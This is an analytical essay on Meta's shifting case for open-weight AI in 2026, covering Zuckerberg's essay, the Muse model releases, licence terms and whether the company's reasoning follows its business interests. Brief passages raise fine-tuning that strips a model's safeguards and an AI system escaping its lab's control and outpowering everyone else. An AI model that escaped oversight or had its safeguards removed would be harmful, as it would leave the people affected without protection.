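Zuckerberg describes AI as probably the most competitive industry in history. He writes that companies copy one another's innovations within months, so even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable". He opposes any general rule that would delay American releases, even by a month. But he accepts that a laboratory more than a few months ahead may sometimes be right to take longer and reduce new risks.

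He wants the United States to keep its export controls on advanced chips, which he thinks have slowed foreign labs. But he opposes restrictions on foreign open models, because they would leave Americans with worse AI to choose from and concentrate power. These positions are compatible because chip controls limit how much computing Chinese developers can do, while a ban on using Kimi or Qwen would mainly hurt the American companies that use them.

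He wants better American competitors rather than a ban. He argues that American laboratories face more restrictions on training data than foreign laboratories do, and that the government should ease those restrictions. He doesn't name them in that passage, though copyright law is presumably one. His stated goal is for American open models to be the best open models in the world, which they could be while still trailing American closed models.

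The most controversial of these proposals concerns distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Chan and Ortutay report that the Trump administration has promised to crack down on Chinese companies that do it. Zuckerberg instead wants to protect the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". He argues that all AI models come from human knowledge, and that American open models will not lead if the law stops their developers from learning from other models.

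This is partly fair. AI companies trained their models on vast amounts of other people's writing, so it is awkward for them to object when someone learns from theirs. It also makes little sense to stop a law-abiding American start-up from doing what Chinese companies do anyway.

But a general right to distil would help Chinese developers too. They could copy a new American model more openly and perhaps more quickly, which would shorten the lead that Zuckerberg says is so valuable. He could try to avoid this by limiting the right to American companies, but he presents distillation as a general principle. Publishing the weights of the best American model would also shorten that lead.

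The checkpoint proposal is more practical because the government could begin its work before a model is finished, without delaying the release. An unfinished model may lack abilities that later training adds, so officials would need to test the final version too. They would also have to guard every copy they received. Zuckerberg says elsewhere in the essay that he fears an imbalance of power between governments and citizens, but he thinks early access would avoid one as long as it did not delay the public release.

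### Glimmer and the models that followed

Zuckerberg promised in the essay that, now that Meta Superintelligence Labs was running, "we will resume releasing some open source models soon". He did not say which models or how far they might lag behind Meta's best.

Muse Glimmer, released the same day, has 30 billion weights and can run on a personal computer. Meta distilled it from Muse Spark for tasks in which an AI agent takes many steps by itself. Meta released it under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence without the two clauses the Open Source Initiative objected to in Llama's licence. People can alter and republish the model without asking Meta. For example, the Hugging Face user arpecious has published a model named *Optime-30B* with Meta's description of Glimmer attached.

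Meta also promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, a more capable model, "in coming weeks", Axios reported. Meta released them just over nine weeks later and launched stronger models in the meantime.

The first of these was Muse Spark 1.3, on 2 September. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Wang called it competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and better than any current Chinese model. Meta had not decided whether to publish the model's weights, but still planned to publish those of version 1.2.

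Constantin also pointed out that the EU AI Act's exemption for open models does not cover those it classes as a systemic risk. Frontier models are likely to be in that class, so a developer that opens its most capable model may get no legal benefit from doing so. Meta could still release such a model openly, but it would have one less reason to do so.

On 12 October, Meta introduced Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. It trained them in a new data centre with roughly a gigawatt of computing capacity, starting from larger base models than it used for Muse Spark. The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* reports that Meta claimed the two models rivalled the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, agreed that they were very strong and, on traditional benchmarks, placed them behind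 only Claude Opus 5.5 and about level with OpenAI's and Google's best models.

Meta did not release the weights of either model. Developers could use Muse Wonder through Meta's API or its programming tool, Muse Code. Only Muse Code subscribers could use Muse Wonder Full. Meta said that Muse Wonder would soon come to its assistant, starting with paying subscribers, and that it would later use the model to develop specialised models for everyone. Zuckerberg had promised in August that everyone would have "free or affordable access" to superintelligence. Meta may well keep that promise, but in October it gave paying users its best model first.

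Meta's launch summary says the company trained the Wonder models to refuse harmful requests while still helping developers and security teams find flaws in their own code. If that works, it would meet part of the need that led Hugging Face to turn to an open model in July. Defenders would still depend on Meta to recognise their requests as legitimate and to keep offering the service.

### Muse Spark Open

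Three days after Wonder, Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open. Because Spark 1.3 had already come out, some observers suspected that safety training had damaged a better model. Lambert thought it much more likely that Meta had given Muse Spark 1.2 extra safety training, which lowered its score on Artificial Analysis's index by about one point. The file name of the main picture in Meta's announcement supports him, as it includes "muse-spark-1-2-open-weights". Meta had therefore kept its August promise, but by then its open model was behind both Spark 1.3 and the Wonder models.

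In its model card, which Lambert quotes, Meta says the extra training should make the model "more robust against misuse as a standalone model without system guardrails". Meta also recommends that developers add their own guardrails.

The training should make casual misuse harder, but fine-tuning could undo it. Meta wrote in the announcement that its tests had shown "strong safeguards across risk categories measured", but it did not mention any tests after hostile fine-tuning, like those OpenAI had reported for gpt-oss. Results from such tests would be the most important ones to see before a release like this.

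### The $20 million clause

Meta released Muse Spark Open under a stricter licence than Glimmer. Researchers and companies may use the model internally, and many developers can build products on it for free. But companies above a revenue limit need a separate agreement with Meta before they sell access to the model. Financial Express reports the limit as $20 million of gross revenue over the previous 12 months, including affiliated companies' revenue. Lambert reports it as $20 million a month, which would be 12 times as high.

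Even at the higher figure, the restriction would affect many more companies than the old clause in Llama's licence, which applied only to those with more than 700 million monthly users. But it is narrower in that it covers only companies that sell the model's services to others. An airline with billions in revenue could apparently use Muse Spark Open to analyse its own maintenance records, while a hosting company a thousandth of its size might need Meta's agreement to offer the model to customers.

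Most people will use the model through hosting companies, so the licence gives Meta a say in the terms of their access. Seven hosts still offered the model on the first day, so the licence did not prevent competition. Any of them above the limit had presumably reached an agreement with Meta beforehand. Financial Express points out that DeepSeek, by contrast, publishes models under licences that let any host sell access without asking.

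Lambert writes that companies must also display "Built with Muse" on their products and follow an acceptable use policy, and that the conditions extend to the model's outputs and to models derived from it. Financial Express reports that developers may distil smaller models from Muse Spark Open, but Lambert thinks it is legally unclear whether they can safely use its answers as training data. That uncertainty is hard to reconcile with Zuckerberg's principle that anyone may learn from what they can observe.

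Lambert expects many people to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only the worst violations. He writes that almost nobody complied with similar requirements to display a model's name. He still considers the licence an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win developers back, particularly since no court has tested its terms. A cautious company with good lawyers might choose a Chinese model because its licence is easier to understand.

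### Who approves a release?

Meta says it released both Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open under its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, the successor to its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of April. Muse Spark Open "met the thresholds our framework requires for release", Meta wrote in October. It did not state the thresholds in the announcement. It referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report soon, as well as a full report on Muse Wonder. The delay matters more for Muse Spark Open, because people would already have copies of the weights when its report came out.

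In August, Zuckerberg had written that neither he nor anyone else should be the "sole decision-maker" on how superintelligence reaches the public. He said Meta would therefore give its independent board of directors the power to approve the company's safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release met them. He encouraged other labs to do something similar and suggested a version for the whole industry.

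Board review improves on a process in which senior managers both write and apply the rules. Directors can ask for evidence, and managers may prepare more carefully if they know somebody will check their work. But Zuckerberg's voting majority lets him replace directors who disagree with him. He also wrote that the board would review each release but did not say whether it could stop one that failed. An outside body with the power to delay a release would be a much stronger check.

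The board's new role also concerns only safety. If Meta builds a safe model but keeps it closed to make money, the directors have no safety criterion to enforce. Their role might prevent a reckless release, but it doesn't assure developers that Meta will publish its next good model.

### Why Wang says the best models stay closed

Wang gave a safety reason in June, when he discussed the original Muse Spark at a technology conference in San Francisco. Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta’s Muse Spark as an ‘Appetizer’* (2026) reports that the model had set off internal warnings during development, including some about biological risks. Wang said Meta had many ways to reduce such risks in its own products, but added, "It's much harder to do that when you open-source the model." Patel had raised the same problem with Zuckerberg in 2024.

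In October, Wang extended this into something closer to a general policy. According to TechCentral.ie, which cites Bloomberg, he said Meta generally does not open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, but wants to keep offering good open models. IT之家's *Meta首席AI官汪滔：不会开源最强模型，但会继续发布优秀开源模型* (2026), a Chinese report based on The Next Web's coverage, gives a similar account.

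The security reason is clear, but the one about performance could mean two things. Wang may have meant that more capable models are more dangerous, which would make it part of the safety reason. Meta could then publish a top model once it had found adequate safeguards. Or he may have meant that performance is a competitive advantage Meta doesn't want to give away, in which case it would wait until the model was no longer among the best. The October releases fit either reading.

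IT之家 contrasted Wang's statement with Zuckerberg's remarks on the Sources podcast five weeks earlier, when he called it extremely dangerous for competitors to train more advanced models and not make them public. Zuckerberg similarly wrote in his August essay that the most dangerous scenario for keeping control over AI would be leading laboratories "training powerful models and keeping them for themselves".

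Whether Meta has contradicted itself depends on what counts as keeping a model for oneself. A laboratory that uses its best model only for its own research clearly does. Meta sells access to Muse Wonder, so customers can use it but can't inspect the weights or keep a copy. If selling access is enough to avoid what Zuckerberg warned against, then OpenAI and Anthropic also avoid it when they sell access to their best models; otherwise, his warning applies to Meta too.

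Wang nevertheless expects open-source AI to dominate the industry and wants the United States to be at its centre, TechCentral.ie reports. He also expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and would welcome it. This is reasonable because the model trails the best Chinese open models, so Chinese developers would gain little they could not get at home, and some might come to prefer Meta's tools. Wang would have more to lose if they could download Muse Wonder.

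## How far do Meta's business interests explain its position?

In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg explained why releasing Llama was good for Meta. It would help Meta avoid depending on a competitor's AI, and outsiders would improve the technology at their own expense. Meta also lost no sales by giving Llama away, because it did not sell access to models until July 2026.

### What Zuckerberg said Meta would gain

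Apple was Mark Zuckerberg's main example of dependence on another company. Many people use Facebook and Instagram on iPhones, so Apple's rules limit what Meta can offer them. Entrepreneur reported that he called this a "major reason" for supporting open-source AI. A company that controlled the leading AI models could likewise raise its prices for Meta or forbid certain features.

This is a good reason for Meta to have its own model, but a closed one would serve just as well. Publishing the weights helps only if it changes what everyone else builds. Chip makers and programmers adapt their products to popular models, and a company whose model nobody else uses has to do that work itself. Zuckerberg wanted them to adapt their products to Llama.

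Zuckerberg's example of outside help was the Open Compute Project, through which Meta had published designs for its servers and data centres. Once many suppliers made equipment to the same designs, Meta could buy it more cheaply. He expected Llama to bring similar savings.

Those savings matter more now that Meta spends so much on computing. *Meta-Aktie*, a German analysis for investors, puts Meta's planned investment for 2026 at $135 billion to $145 billion, mostly for data centres. If outside programmers found a way to do the same work with 1% less equipment, Meta would save about $1.4 billion. Meta would need 5.8 million subscribers paying $20 a month to take in that much in a year.

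But Meta can get much of this benefit without publishing its best model. With Muse Spark Open, Meta supplied specialised code that made the model run 3% faster on one of AMD's chips. Anyone who improves that code may also help Meta run its closed models more cheaply. Meta can even benefit when programmers improve vLLM to run Qwen or Kimi, because the same program runs Meta's models.

### Making a complement cheap

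The economics of complements explains why a company might give away a model as expensive to develop as Llama. Two products are complements if a lower price for one increases demand for the other, as with cars and petrol. A company that sells one therefore gains when the other becomes cheaper, and may be willing to pay to make that happen.

Suppose a shop has $500 a month for promotion and spends $100 on an AI service that makes pictures and $400 on Instagram advertisements. If the price of the AI service falls to $20 and the shop spends the savings on more advertisements, Meta's income from the shop rises by a fifth, to $480, even though Meta has sold no AI.

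Meta is in almost exactly this position. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports revenue of $64.6 billion for July to September 2026, and *Meta-Aktie* attributes $63.1 billion of it to advertising. AI also improves Meta's advertising. The online marketing publication PPC Land reports that Meta's automated advertising tools were handling sales at a rate of more than $75 billion a year by the second quarter.

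Cheap models also hurt companies that depend on selling them. An open model limits what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge, leaving them less money to train their next models, while Meta can pay for its own with advertising revenue. Zuckerberg did not list this advantage among his reasons in 2024, but he contrasted Meta with closed companies whose revenue depended on selling access.

The theory explains why Meta would want AI to be cheap but not why it would want AI to be open, since Meta can sell a closed model at a low price. In November 2026, it launched Muse Ember, a small model for repetitive work, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, according to Mint. This puts pressure on competitors to lower their prices without giving them access to the model's weights.

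Meta first charged businesses for access to one of its models in July, with Muse Spark 1.1. Zuckerberg said it cost roughly a quarter of what Anthropic and OpenAI charged for comparable models, according to Quartz (2026). CNA's *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.1 with preview open to developers* noted that it cost more than either company's cheapest models, though less than Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Decoder still saw the price as a warning to companies that only sell AI. Llama had been the open alternative to OpenAI, but *Meta Sparks A Price War* now described Meta as a "low-cost, high-value competitor".

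### What Meta sells now

Mynavi News' *Meta、新AIモデル「Muse Wonder」発表* (2026) gives the API price of Muse Wonder as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. Meta's older and smaller models are much cheaper. For a job that uses three million input tokens and one million output tokens, a customer would pay:

- **Muse Wonder:** $32
- **Muse Spark 1.3:** $8
- **Muse Ember:** $0.80

Meta also offers a "contributor" price for Muse Spark 1.3, at which the same job would cost $0.50, according to LiteLLM's *Day 0 support*. The name suggests these customers let Meta learn from their work in return for the discount. If so, Meta values the data at many times what these customers pay.

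Subscriptions are the other source of income. Meta sells Muse Wonder Full only with the two larger plans for its programming tool, Muse Code. Its personal agent, Muse, has a free version and subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Wang told Axios that the free version should be enough for the vast majority of people and that subscriptions help pay for the computing. The agent has no advertising, but Meta is looking for ways to earn money when people shop through it.

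Meta's revenue from selling AI is still tiny beside its advertising revenue. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had opened Muse accounts by October. If 10 million of them paid $20 a month, Meta would take in $600 million a quarter, less than 1% of what it earns from advertising. To earn 1% of its advertising revenue from Muse Wonder's output tokens, it would have to sell about 32 trillion of them a quarter. Meta's revenue from everything except advertising, including headsets, glasses and any AI sales, was only about $1.5 billion in the third quarter.

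Meta did not need income from models in 2026, but it does need a return on its investment. *Meta-Aktie* reports that Meta invested $34.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its operations brought in. From January, Meta will create a class of non-voting shares, which will let it raise money without weakening Zuckerberg's control. On the October earnings call, he said he hoped Muse would become highly profitable within a few years, according to Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事* (2026).

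A simple inequality shows how the calculation has changed. If Meta cares only about money, it should publish a model when

S + C > L,

where S is what it saves through outside improvements, C is what it gains from cheaper AI in general, and L is the income it loses because people can get the same model elsewhere. In 2024, L was close to zero, so almost any benefit was enough. By late 2026, L was considerable for Muse Wonder, especially counting the income Meta hoped to earn later. It was much smaller for Muse Spark Open, because Meta was already selling a better version and the licence stopped large hosting companies from selling access without an agreement.

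The inequality therefore predicts the October releases quite well, although a rule based only on safety could have led to the same choice.

### The argument in 2024 and in 2026

Zuckerberg's argument changed along with Meta's business. The table compares what he said in 2024, mainly in the July letter, with his August 2026 essay and what Meta has done since.

| Subject | 2024 | 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
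| Selling access to models | This is not Meta's business | Meta sells access through an API and by subscription | Dropped |
| Value of a lead | Publishing a model gives away no "massive advantage" | Even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable" | Dropped |
| Theft | China would probably get closed models anyway | The essay does not mention theft | Dropped |
| Safeguard against misuse | Everyone can have the weights of similar models | Everyone can use a capable agent, whoever holds the weights | Qualified |
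| American open models | Llama should lead the whole field | American open models should be the best open ones | Qualified |
| Later releases | Models must be open "generation after generation" | Meta will release "some" models "soon" | Qualified |
| Outside scrutiny | It makes open software more secure | It makes open software more secure | Kept |
| Concentrated power | It may be as dangerous as spreading AI widely | It is the central danger | Kept |

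Zuckerberg's change of view about the value of a lead is the most revealing. Both times, he started from the fact that AI companies are close behind one another. In 2024 he concluded that publishing a model gave away little, because competitors had something nearly as good, but in 2026 he concluded that even a short lead was very valuable, because people always want the most advanced model.

These claims are compatible if a small lead can be worth a lot of money. But then Meta gives away something valuable whenever it publishes its best model, a cost he played down in 2024.

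Even in 2024, he thought short leads mattered between the United States and China. Only later did he say that they mattered between companies.

The safeguard also changed in a way that suits Meta. People who use a Muse agent depend on Meta's servers, and few companies are better placed to give agents to billions of people, since 3.64 billion use at least one of Meta's apps every day. Zuckerberg still calls open source an important protection against centralisation, but it is now one part of a plan that mostly involves distributing Meta's products.

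Zuckerberg was more candid about Meta's interests in 2024 than in 2026. By PPC Land's count, his 2026 essay runs to about 6,500 words and never mentions advertising, subscriptions or profit. He did disclose that Meta would charge some people, through an auction for extra computing. But he presented Meta as the company mainly building superintelligence for individuals, without explaining how it would make money from them.

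### Does selling access count as sharing?

Zuckerberg warned that if laboratories keep powerful models "for themselves", nobody else's systems could check the resulting superintelligence. Selling access to Muse Wonder avoids that danger only if customers could use it to keep Meta, or Meta's own AI, in check.

In ordinary circumstances, businesses could probably use Meta's models to defend themselves to some extent, even against Meta's AI. A bank, for example, can use Muse Wonder to look for weaknesses in its own network, including ones that Meta's AI might exploit. Meta has also made access fairly broad. By November 2026, businesses could use Muse Wonder through Google Cloud, as Business Today's *Sundar Pichai welcomes Mark Zuckerberg's Meta AI models to Google Cloud* reported, although Google sells its competing Gemini models there.

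But Zuckerberg was worried that a laboratory, or an AI system it had lost control of, might become more powerful than everyone else. Whoever controlled the servers could then cut customers off when they most needed the model, while customers who had downloaded the weights could keep using it. Selling access therefore provides a check on that power only as long as Meta chooses to keep the access open.

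Outsiders have less access to Muse Wonder Full, which Meta used to train Muse Ember. They can use it only through Muse Code and on Meta's terms, though Meta is far from keeping the model secret.

So selling access only partly answers the warning. Meta can claim to have done more than Anthropic because it has also published Muse Spark Open and Muse Glimmer, but those models would be a weaker check on a superintelligence than Meta's best model.

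### Openness as a political argument

A company can also face lighter regulation under the EU AI Act if its models are open. Constantin writes that "genuinely open-source" models are exempt from part of Article 53, so the old dispute over whether to call Llama open source has legal consequences. A company that persuades regulators to accept a loose definition of the term has fewer duties to meet.

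But the exemption doesn't explain much of what Meta did in 2026, because it probably doesn't cover Meta's most capable models. Meta also restricted commercial hosting of Muse Spark Open. If it had mainly wanted the exemption for that model, it should have chosen a standard open-source licence, as it did for Muse Glimmer.

Meta has used openness in broader political arguments too. In their 2024 article on Europe, Zuckerberg and Ek combined the case for open models with a complaint about privacy regulators. Those regulators were concerned with how Meta got its training data, which would have been an issue even with closed models. When Meta resumed open releases in August 2026, Fortune suggested that the company hoped to use openness as a political argument for government support.

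Several policies in Zuckerberg's essay would help Meta directly. A right to distil other companies' models is most useful to a company trying to catch up. Looser rules on training data would lower Meta's costs. PPC Land notes that export controls on chips restrain Meta's foreign competitors without reducing Meta's own supply.

His opposition to restricting foreign open models is different. Meta now sells cheap models to developers and publishes open ones, so a ban on Kimi and Qwen would remove some of its strongest competition in the United States. But it would also make AI more expensive for the businesses that advertise with Meta, and Meta might lose the chance to learn from Chinese models. Still, a company concerned only with its sales to developers would probably want the ban, or at least keep quiet about it.

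### Honest revision or motivated reasoning?

Motivated reasoning means reaching a conclusion partly because one wants it to be true. People who do this are often sincere, but they look hard for reasons to support the conclusion they prefer and demand much better evidence for anything against it. Someone who honestly revises a view because the facts have changed may also reach a convenient conclusion. Nobody can directly observe which of these applies to Zuckerberg, but his record gives some clues.

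Zuckerberg stated his conditions for releasing model weights in advance, which counts in his favour. Meta judged Muse Spark to be high risk without safeguards, so keeping its weights private was consistent with the safety condition he had given Dwarkesh Patel two years earlier.

He had also told Patel about the commercial condition, which is that releases should serve Meta's interests. Disclosing it was honest, but a condition based on those interests can't show that his reasoning was independent of them.

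Another clue is whether Meta has acted on its argument when doing so could hurt its business. Llama 3.1 is weak evidence, because Meta had no model sales to lose by publishing it. Muse Spark Open is somewhat better evidence, because hosting companies can now offer a model that competes with one Meta sells. Meta limited that competition by waiting until it had stronger models and by writing a restrictive licence. The clearest evidence would be for Meta to publish Muse Wonder with adequate safeguards, or to explain which danger prevents it, but so far it has done neither.

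It also matters whether his premises changed only when Meta's interests did. The three he dropped had all suggested that Meta would lose little by giving a model away, and he dropped them as Meta began to sell models and once again had a lead worth protecting. The two he kept did Meta no harm. One of the three described Meta's business, so he had to drop it when the business changed. He may have left out the premise about theft because the essay was about other things. His new view of short leads is harder to explain in either of these ways, since AI was already highly competitive in 2024, as he said then.

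This is moderately strong evidence of motivated reasoning about what Meta loses when it publishes a model. It is much weaker evidence that motivated reasoning explains Zuckerberg's fear of concentrated power, which he expressed before Meta had anything to sell and has kept since. Meta's interests also seem to explain which models it publishes, and when, better than they explain his views on superintelligence.

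### Closed laboratories have interests too

OpenAI and Anthropic lose customers whenever a good open model appears, so their warnings about such models serve their business interests, just as Zuckerberg's arguments serve Meta's. PPC Land reports that in July 2026, a letter signed by 77 companies, including Meta, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI, led to accusations that Anthropic wanted to ban open-weight models. The accusations were disputed.

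OpenAI published gpt-oss and tested versions that it had fine-tuned for harmful uses. A company that opposed open models only to protect its sales would have had little reason to run those tests, and even less to publish the model. But gpt-oss was much weaker than OpenAI's best closed models, so OpenAI gave up little by releasing it, just as Meta gave up little by releasing Muse Spark Open.

Anthropic has more clearly acted against its financial interest by refusing to sell Claude in China, which fits its warnings about Chinese access to advanced AI. That decision is weaker evidence of its view of open models in general. Anthropic would provide better evidence if it said which test results would persuade it that a particular open release was safe, and then supported such a release even if it took customers from Claude.

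### Why an interested argument may still be sound

A company's interest in a conclusion affects how much its word is worth. Suppose you think an argument is as likely to be sound as not, and that Meta would make it with probability 0.95 if it were sound and 0.90 if it weren't. After hearing Meta make it, you should put the probability that it is sound at

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%.

Meta's support is almost no evidence that the argument is sound, because Meta would probably have made it anyway. Suppose instead that a company makes an argument that would cost it money, and that it had a 40% chance of doing so if the argument were sound and a 10% chance if it weren't. The probability that the argument is sound then rises from 50% to 80%. The figures are invented, but they show why people pay attention when a company speaks against its own interests.

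In the first case the probability stays at about one half, so Meta's interest is no evidence against the argument either. Learning more requires examining the argument itself. Anyone can check whether leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's requests during its investigation, or whether fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards, and the answers don't depend on who profits from them.

Meta's business interests matter most where outsiders have to rely on Meta's own claims, as people did when they downloaded Muse Spark Open before the company published its full evaluation report.
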